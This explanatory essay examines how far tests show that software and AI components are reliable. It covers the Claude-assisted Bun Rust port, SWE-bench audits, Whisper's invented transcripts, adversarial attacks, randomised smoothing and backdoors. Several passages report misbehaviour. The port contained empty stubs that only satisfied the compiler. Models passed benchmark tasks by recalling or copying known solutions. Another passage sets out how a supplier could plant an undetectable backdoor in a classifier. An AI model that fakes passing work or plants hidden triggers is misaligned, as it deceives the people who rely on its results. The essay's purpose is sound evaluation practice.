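The first stable release in Rust was due on 7 July and came out on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written during the wait, Piirainen, a disappointed user, pointed to repeated delays and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. He also argued that the amount of "unsafe" Rust in the new code undermined the reason for the port. Sumner had put the unsafe share at about 4% of the code, much of it single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries.

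The port's accuracy is hard to judge from the releases themselves. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from those written for Node.js, the older runtime that Bun imitates. But that period began well before the port, and the team also rewrote Bun's HTTP modules for the same release, so a bug in those modules could come from either the port or that rewrite.

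Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September and fixed 202 issues. One was a security flaw. When Bun made an encrypted connection, it could check the server's certificate against a name supplied in the request instead of the one in the web address. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) calls this an insecure default and says it matched a Node.js module's behavior, which suggests a design decision more than a translation error. Version 1.4.3, on 10 October, fixed another 166 issues. These totals show that Bun still has many bugs, as it did in Zig. Finding out how many came from the port would require running each failing case on the last Zig version, 1.3.14.

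### When the tests guide the work

Failures in Bun's test suite determined what Claude fixed next, and the suite's eventual success was the main evidence for merging. That success is weaker evidence because the same tests had guided the fixes.

Suppose a translation gets 5% of 10,000 behaviours wrong, and the tests cover a random 9,000 of them. On the first run about 450 tests fail, which correctly suggests that about 5% of the untested behaviours are wrong too. A model then revises the program until all the tests pass. If each fix repairs only the tested behaviour, about 50 of the 1,000 untested behaviours are still wrong. If the fixes remove underlying causes, far fewer may be wrong. All the tests pass in both cases, so the pass rate no longer indicates how many untested behaviours are wrong.

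The passing tests still show that the program gives the right results on the tested inputs. But they are no longer an independent sample of its behaviour, so the 100% pass rate can't be used to estimate its accuracy on other inputs. The same is true of a network's accuracy on its own training examples. In an extreme case, the Bun port contained empty stubs that satisfied the compiler but didn't implement the functions.

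One remedy is to hold out a random part of the test suite before the work starts, keep it from the model and run it only at the end. Bun's suite had 4,174 test files on Debian, so a tenth would have been about 417. If eight of those had failed, the team could have estimated that about 2% of comparable files would fail too, and calculated a statistical bound on the failure rate. It is better to hold out whole files than single tests, because tests in one file often check nearly the same thing.

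If held-out tests are the only tests of a feature, nobody finds its bugs until the end. They also work only once, because after a model fixes the failures they reveal, they have guided the work too. Tests borrowed from another project can have the same problem. For example, the Node.js tests came from outside Bun, but Bun's team now runs them on every change. If the tests are public, the model may also have seen them in training.

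Fuzzing after the work is finished avoids some of this, because it creates inputs that did not exist while the model was revising the program. After the merge, the Bun team set up coverage-guided fuzzing of all its parsers. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. These results are useful evidence about the parsers, but fuzzing them would not have revealed the missing call in the development server. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would also miss any wrong answer that the program returned without crashing.

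Comparing the fuzzed program with the original closes that gap, but someone then has to sort through the differences. Sumner reported that version 1.4.0 fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig version still had, and a thorough comparison would flag each fix as a mismatch.

The team did use differential testing on a later port. Bun 1.4.3 includes a type checker translated from Microsoft's, which passes all 51,210 checks in the TypeScript conformance suite. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, writes that for something so complex "conformance tests aren't enough". The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two checkers' error messages, which had to match in file, line, column and error code. Broken projects were a sensible choice because they produce many errors to compare and make both programs run code that tidy test cases rarely reach.

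### Varying the program as well as its input

The Bun port is a single case without a control. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, tested machine translation more systematically, on 16 scientific programs from seven fields. Three language models translated the programs from CUDA, which runs on Nvidia's graphics processors, to OpenMP, which runs on many kinds of hardware. Members of the same group had developed the models specially for such work, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often a general model, such as the one behind the Bun port, would make errors.

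The method adds metamorphic testing, which checks a required relation between outputs, here that equivalent programs get equivalent translations. The tool rewrites the CUDA program without changing what it does, for example by adding unused variables, and has the model translate the new version. It then runs the original and the translation with the same settings, generated by a grammar-based fuzzer, and compares their results, allowing for small rounding differences. Because the results are compared with the original's, a model can't pass by producing the same wrong program every time.

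Compiling was a poor guide to correctness. Up to 94% of translations compiled for one program and up to 100% for another, but none were correct for either. For two other programs, the compilation and correctness rates both reached 100%. When the models translated only the core computing functions, up to 72% of the results were correct. Translating whole programs was much harder, and one of the three models produced no whole-program translations that compiled.

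One of the programs in which every translation was wrong simulates neurons. After a neuron fires, it can't fire again until a short recovery period has passed, and one line of the program counts that period down. Ludwig and colleagues had inserted two unused variables just before this line. The model removed them, which was harmless, but it also removed the countdown. The translation compiled and gave the same results as the original on three of the developers' test inputs, which simulated between 10 and 50 time steps. The program outputs only which neurons fire in the final step, so a test can detect the missing line only if its absence changes which neurons fire in that step.

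## Estimating a failure rate from random tests

A tester can put a bound on a program's failure rate in use by drawing test inputs at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. The tests in a suite like Bun's can't show how often a program will fail, because nobody chose them in those proportions.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose a component fails on a random input with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

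(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

This means that a component with a failure rate of 3/n or more would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing all the tests. The chance that the component meets the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a good component was before the tests.

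Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean tests, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. If one test fails, the tester has to work with the probability of at most one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.7/n. One failure in 2,995 tests therefore raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. With one failure, a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires 4,742 tests. The tester should choose the number of tests in advance, because adding more after a bad result gives a poor component another opportunity to pass.

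### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours of operation. At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of T hours without failure is e^(−λT), so after T failure-free hours the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/T.

Civil aviation regulators allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this rate comes from wanting no such failure in all the flights made by one type of airliner, which total 100 million to a billion and average about 90 minutes each. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

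Bloomfield and Rushby give a smaller figure, around 115,000 years, which is a billion hours. They use Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's rule that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving t more hours after T hours without failure is T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. So 115,000 years without failure would give even odds of surviving the next billion hours, while the 95% bound on the rate would still be three failures per billion hours. By the same formula, a 95% chance of surviving the next billion hours requires 19 billion hours without failure, or more than two million years.

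Testing cannot feasibly reach any of these figures. Even 1,000 copies on test at once would need more than a century to accumulate a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing can establish such rates, and that redundancy does not help. Engineers might calculate that several separately written versions of a program will almost never fail together, but this assumes that the versions fail independently. Checking that assumption would require measuring how often they fail together, which is too rare to measure. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and found that it was not enough to establish such low rates either.

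Aircraft makers meet the requirement because they examine the design before testing it, and prior confidence that the design has few faults reduces the testing needed.

### How the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests come from the operational profile. Suppose 3,000 tests found no failures, but all of them used daytime images and 2% of real use is at night. The component might fail on every night-time image, so the tests support a failure rate below about 2.1%, not 0.1%. Any inputs that the tests leave out add their full share of use to the bound. To claim one failure in a million, the tester would have to know that the tests omit less than a millionth of use. A random sample also does not represent the inputs that an attacker would construct.

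The bound also assumes independent tests. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover 100 seconds of one drive in one kind of weather. A component that handles the first frame will probably handle most of the others, so the frames provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

The component must also stay the same. Retraining produces a new component with no test record, and a new prompt or an unannounced update from an online supplier can do the same. A developer who repairs the component after each failure and starts again is testing a series of components, and a bad one can pass by luck. If every version has a true failure rate of one in a thousand uses, each has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests, and the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is better than even. Bloomfield and Rushby also point to effects that build up over time, such as data accumulating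 inside the system. A program that slowly fills its memory can pass any number of short tests and still fail after running for more than a week.

### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. If it accepts a share m of the wrong outputs, the tester sees only the remaining failures, and the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)). Missing half the failures therefore doubles the bound. If the oracle rejects one in every thousand correct outputs, it would report about 3,000 failures in 3 million tests of a perfect component, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

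The SWE-bench tests show how large such errors can be. Developers use them to compare how well language models program. Each task describes a real fault in a software project, and hidden tests check whether the model's repair is correct. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers select 500 tasks with sound tests, called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

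The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model had failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If the tests rejected correct repairs on all 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already scored 80.9%.

Models also passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory, so their scores partly measured recall of training data.

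OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by software agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. They disagreed most about tests weak enough to accept an incomplete repair. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A separate audit of the whole set, included in the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

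The scores support OpenAI's conclusion, although the company has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. With this many errors in the oracle, the scores can't distinguish a component that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10%.

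### Sentences nobody spoke

The usual measure for speech transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Each word of an invented sentence counts as one error, the same as a misspelled word. When nobody is speaking, the correct transcript has no words, so the rate is undefined.

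The best-known study of invented text, *Careless Whisper* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues took nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They split the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them all through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they used a program to find segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the correct transcript. People then checked these segments by hand.

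The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts affected, 38% contained something they classed as harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a link to a website. In one, a speaker describes a call to the fire department, and Whisper adds a blood-soaked stroller. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since there was no speech for 41% of the aphasia recordings' duration, compared with 15% for the control group. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

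The 187 inventions would barely have changed the word error rate. The segments contained about 189,000 words, so if each invention added ten words, together they raised the rate by about one percentage point, as much as mishearing one word in a hundred. Readers are less likely to notice the inventions, though, because a misheard word usually stands out and a fluent sentence gives them no reason to doubt it.

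In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced invented text. In the spring, the same segments had produced invented text in 312 of 374 runs, so Whisper had clearly improved, and the 1.4% no longer described the service customers were using. The researchers also ran another 250 segments, drawn at random from the full set, and found one new case of invented text. By the rule for one failure, the upper bound on the overall rate is about 1.9%, so this sample alone could not show that the rate had fallen below 1.4%.

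Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through five other companies' recognisers, found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. Later results contradict their conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several recognisers on recordings of noise alone. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers had assembled the test set.

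Recent work on Whisper has focused on audio without speech, where the oracle is simple because any output is an error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect the text Whisper invents. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reported that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of the clips in one collection. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and SparseAutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reported 86.9% for the same version on another collection. The two figures can both be right because the collections contain different sounds.

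Developers can reduce these rates considerably. Aparin and colleagues cut their rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal signals while it ran, though this slightly increased errors on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. But 27% is still high for an office that records calls automatically. If 5% of its clips contain no speech, the unmodified recogniser would invent text in 2 to 4% of all clips at the rates above, and the adjusted one in over 1%.

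The office would do better to measure its own rate. If it checked 299 ten-second clips and found no invented text, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one clip in a hundred contains any. A person could listen to those clips in under an hour. At the same confidence, showing a rate below one in a thousand would take over eight hours of listening, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work.

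A second recogniser could replace the listener, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. Zolkepli points out that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from Whisper's transcripts. If either model agrees with Whisper, that is weaker evidence than agreement from a person.

### Ranges with a known error rate

A failure rate describes the component as a whole, whereas conformal prediction attaches a set of possible answers to each output. It guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true answer. The method works with any component but needs a calibration sample of inputs with known answers.

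For each of the n calibration inputs, the engineer computes a score that measures how far the output was from the truth. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the largest acceptable share of cases in which the set misses the truth. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score would be no more than this score, q.

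Suppose engineers take one image from each of 19 taxi runs and compare TaxiNet's estimate of the aircraft's position with the true position. The three largest errors are 1.1, 1.4 and 2.6 metres. For α = 0.1, q is the 18th smallest error (⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18), which is 1.4 metres. If the network next estimates that the aircraft is 0.5 metres to the right of the centre line, the set runs from 0.9 metres left of the line to 1.9 metres right of it.

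The guarantee holds because, if the new run is of the same kind as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 18th calibration error only if it takes one of the last two places, which has a probability of 10%. Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability, which means that the order in which the examples arrived makes no difference to their joint probability. The assumption fails when the season or camera changes, or when the system is calibrated on consecutive frames from one run and the result is used on another.

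The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If a tenth of runs take place at dusk, the sets could contain the truth 99% of the time in daylight and only 9% at dusk, and the average would still be 90%. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples too. With only 19 calibration examples, there is about an 8% chance that the sets will contain the truth less than 80% of the time.

The method also needs many examples to guarantee a low failure rate. For α = 0.001, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list unless the engineer has at least 999 calibration examples. With fewer, the guarantee holds only for the set of all possible answers. Transcripts and programs are harder still, because they have too many possible answers to list, and a set of thousands of transcripts is of little use.

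### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so each input has its own probability of failure. One input may fail once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion, yet both can pass a single test. Forecasters try to use these probabilities, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't record.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each of a few hundred queries, then predicted the highest probability among tens of thousands. They assumed that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under their assumption, it falls by another third each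 time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the worst query in 10,000 would fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape and fitted it to the ten highest values in each evaluation sample.

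Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models on requests for dangerous information. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest value among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the values instead of only the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

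No test on a small sample can confirm that the tail keeps its shape. If one query in 50,000 triggers a separate fault, a sample of 900 will probably contain no such query, so its ten highest values won't reflect the fault. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if users changed their behaviour.

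The forecasts need accurate probabilities for single queries, which is expensive when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With original probabilities p(x), altered probabilities q(x), and h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is:

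(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 500 samples, and the original was on average 2,000 times less likely to produce those failing outputs. The original's estimated failure rate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would have had only a 5% chance of producing any failures. In experiments on small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

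The same experiments show that a single pass is weak evidence that a model will keep passing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Harmless-looking changes in wording also affected the results, and for one request to another model, Phi-4, they raised the probability of a harmful answer from below one in a million to 0.19.

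Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on held-back queries, with good results. But the queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so for nearly every held-back query the evaluation sample contained other rewordings of the same request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it uses another language model to classify outputs as failures. If that classifier misses one harmful output in ten, the estimate will be too low however many samples are used.

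These studies were about harmful answers, but a program translator that samples its output has the same property. It might drop a necessary line once in 10,000 attempts at a given program, and running it once on each of 1,000 programs would probably not reveal the error.

### A certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators use statistical tests to certify AI systems. They observe that the European Union's AI Act and similar rules require developers to keep risk acceptable but don't define acceptable risk numerically. In their proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must tolerate. The developer must then show that the failure rate within that range is no higher than δ.

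RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped to develop, estimate the failure rate. RoMA starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly disturbed copies within ε. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values are normally distributed, or become so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can differ from the true average.

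Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, so an outside body could repeat the test. On ACAS Xu networks of 300 units, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

That accuracy is not enough for Levy and Perl's main example, an emergency braking system for cars with δ set at one failure in a billion hours. They describe the procedure for this example but report no measured failure rate. On a normal curve, one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of a few thousand copies has no data. A normality test can confirm the curve's shape only near the middle, so RoMA, like the forecasts above, relies on an unchecked assumption about the tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption sometimes fails, and that random copies may miss a narrow region where the network goes wrong.

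Hoeffding's inequality requires even more images, ln(100)/(2t²) for a margin of t with 99% confidence. With t at one in a billion, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images per second. The units also differ, because the test measures failures per disturbed image and the limit is in failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour.

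A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians outright could still pass, because the test leaves those pedestrians out. gRoMA therefore measures robustness, but the proposal presents the result as a bound on the system's true failure rate.

The proposal's first stage doesn't depend on these tools, and it is useful to make an authority publicly state an acceptable failure rate before testing begins. If the authority accepts one failure in a thousand, it could draw its own secret sample of 4,603 pedestrian images from real driving. If a detector missed none of them, the authority could certify with 99% confidence that the detector meets that rate.

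## Inputs chosen by an attacker

If a detector finds every pedestrian in 4,603 random road images, that is good evidence of how well it detects pedestrians as they ordinarily appear. It is little evidence of how well it detects someone wearing a shirt designed to defeat it, because such shirts hardly ever turn up in a random sample. A failure rate is an average over the operational profile, but an attacker can ignore that profile and choose an input that makes the component fail.

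Suppose a component fails only when 64 particular bits of its input, such as the lowest bits of 64 pixels, form one pattern. A random input has that pattern with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so a billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of finding the failure. At a billion tests per second, finding it would take 585 years on average. After a billion clean tests, the tester can correctly claim a failure rate below three in a billion on random inputs. But anyone who knows the pattern can make the component fail at the first attempt. If one input in a thousand comes from someone who uses the pattern, the component fails at least once in a thousand uses on average.

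### Searching for failures

Testers can look for such inputs with an adversarial search, which starts from an input the component handles correctly, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and tries to find a small change that alters the answer. If the search program has the network's weights, it can calculate for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would lower the score of the correct label. It then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the permitted distance ε, and repeats. If the label changes, the program has found a counterexample to local robustness.

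Random noise of the same size rarely does as much damage. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of equal size. Random changes mostly cancel out, but the search chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction, so it moves about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528). A network can therefore classify thousands of noisy images correctly and still fail on one found by a search.

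A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out counterexamples among the images it didn't try. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it shows only that a specific attack failed. A defence can also defeat the search without removing the counterexamples. For example, if a system rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the program can't calculate which way to change the pixels to cause an error, even though a larger change may still alter the label.

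Many published defences passed their developers' tests and then failed against better attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. The usual remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't measure the share of all defences that would fail. It does show that a published adaptive evaluation can miss a working attack. No single attack strategy would have defeated all thirteen.

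*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out what an evaluation needs. The developers must specify the defence completely before anyone designs the attack, and if they change the defence afterwards, the evaluator has to attack the new version. The evaluator should also try several attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. If one attack succeeds on 40 images out of 100 and another on a different 40, testing with either one alone would suggest that the defence protects 60% of images, but only 20% survive both.

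*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) partially broke a recent defence using only existing techniques, but found that standard attack software such as AutoAttack was not enough to evaluate it. It adds that evaluators must also test their attacks, since a bug in the attack can make a weak defence look strong.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate of robustness covers every input within a stated distance, including those no attack has tried. Proofs that analyse the network's weights can provide one, but they struggle with large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues' version has four steps:

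1. Add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the input x, and run the original classifier f on the result.
2. Repeat this with fresh noise, typically 100 times, and note which class gets the most votes. The smoothed classifier g is defined as the one that returns the class f would choose most often over all possible noise.
3. Draw a new and much larger set of noisy copies, typically 100,000. From the number of votes for the chosen class, calculate a lower bound p on its true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
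4. If p is above one half, certify that g returns this class for every input within distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p) of x. Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To derive R, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ, of length ‖δ‖. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The tester knows only that f chose the right class on at least a share p of the original cloud, so must allow for the f that would lose the most votes after the shift. Cohen and colleagues show that for this worst f, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift.

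Only the noise in the direction of the shift then matters, and it follows an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the right side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attacker moves the cloud's centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share still on the right side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For the worst-case f, the share of votes stays above one half if ‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so the certificate holds for it too.

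With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If the attacker shifts the image by a distance of 1, the class keeps at least 63% of the vote. Establishing p = 0.99 from 100,000 copies takes about 99,100 votes for the class.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If f assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 when σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous copies. Increasing σ also raises this limit, but it makes the images harder for f to recognise.

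### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the installed system must add noise and take a vote on every input. A system that runs f once on the clean image has no certificate. Each certificate covers only the input x and nearby inputs, so the next image needs its own. It guarantees that the answer is stable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct, and sampling gives each certificate up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

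Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a distance of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 numbers would change each number by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing every number by 2% of the brightness range would produce a distance of 7.8. A sticker that changed a thousand of the numbers by half the brightness range would produce a distance of about 16, far outside the certificate.

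Text needs a different measure. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies robustness within a Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. RanMASK, an older method used as a baseline in that paper, certifies robustness only within a Hamming distance, which counts substitutions. A RanMASK certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who inserts one word into a spam message.

Researchers measure the method's success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that g labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Certifying at a radius of 3 required heavy noise, which reduced that classifier's accuracy to 44% even without an attack.

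Accuracy has improved since 2019, partly because newer systems remove much of the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also chooses a noise level for each input, since light noise is better for small radii and heavy noise for large ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 by a fifth over earlier methods that adapt the noise, but it takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than road scenes, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25.

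The amount of computation required remains a serious obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put it at 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. They add that smoothing works poorly unless the network's training included noisy images, although the theorem holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so an hour of video at 30 frames per second would have taken 137 days. Getting g's answer without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also make g abstain more often with a change slightly smaller than R.

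*RRISE* (2026) still describes certification by sampling as hard to use where a system must respond quickly. The faster methods weaken the guarantee or add assumptions. Lin and colleagues make certification up to 494 times faster on small devices by replacing most runs with a calculation, but the calculation assumes the network is approximately linear around the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the total from 2,000 runs to 51 by using a substitute for the certification step that needs less computation, but it bounds only the average error over many inputs, so any one certificate may be wrong. An average is less useful when an attacker chooses the input, though the paper reports that its bound held under one attack designed to break smoothing.

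### A component from an untrusted trainer

Whoever trains the component can build failures into it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But a malicious supplier might have planted a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

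The paper proves that there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect, meaning no test whose running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. This guarantee of undetectability depends on what the examiner can see.

If the examiner can only run the classifier, a trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any model. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). Without the backdoor's key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key create new ones. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

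When the examiner has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. For networks with cosine units, the proof assumes that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data. The trainer can use the agreed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers, so an audit of the data and code would find nothing wrong.

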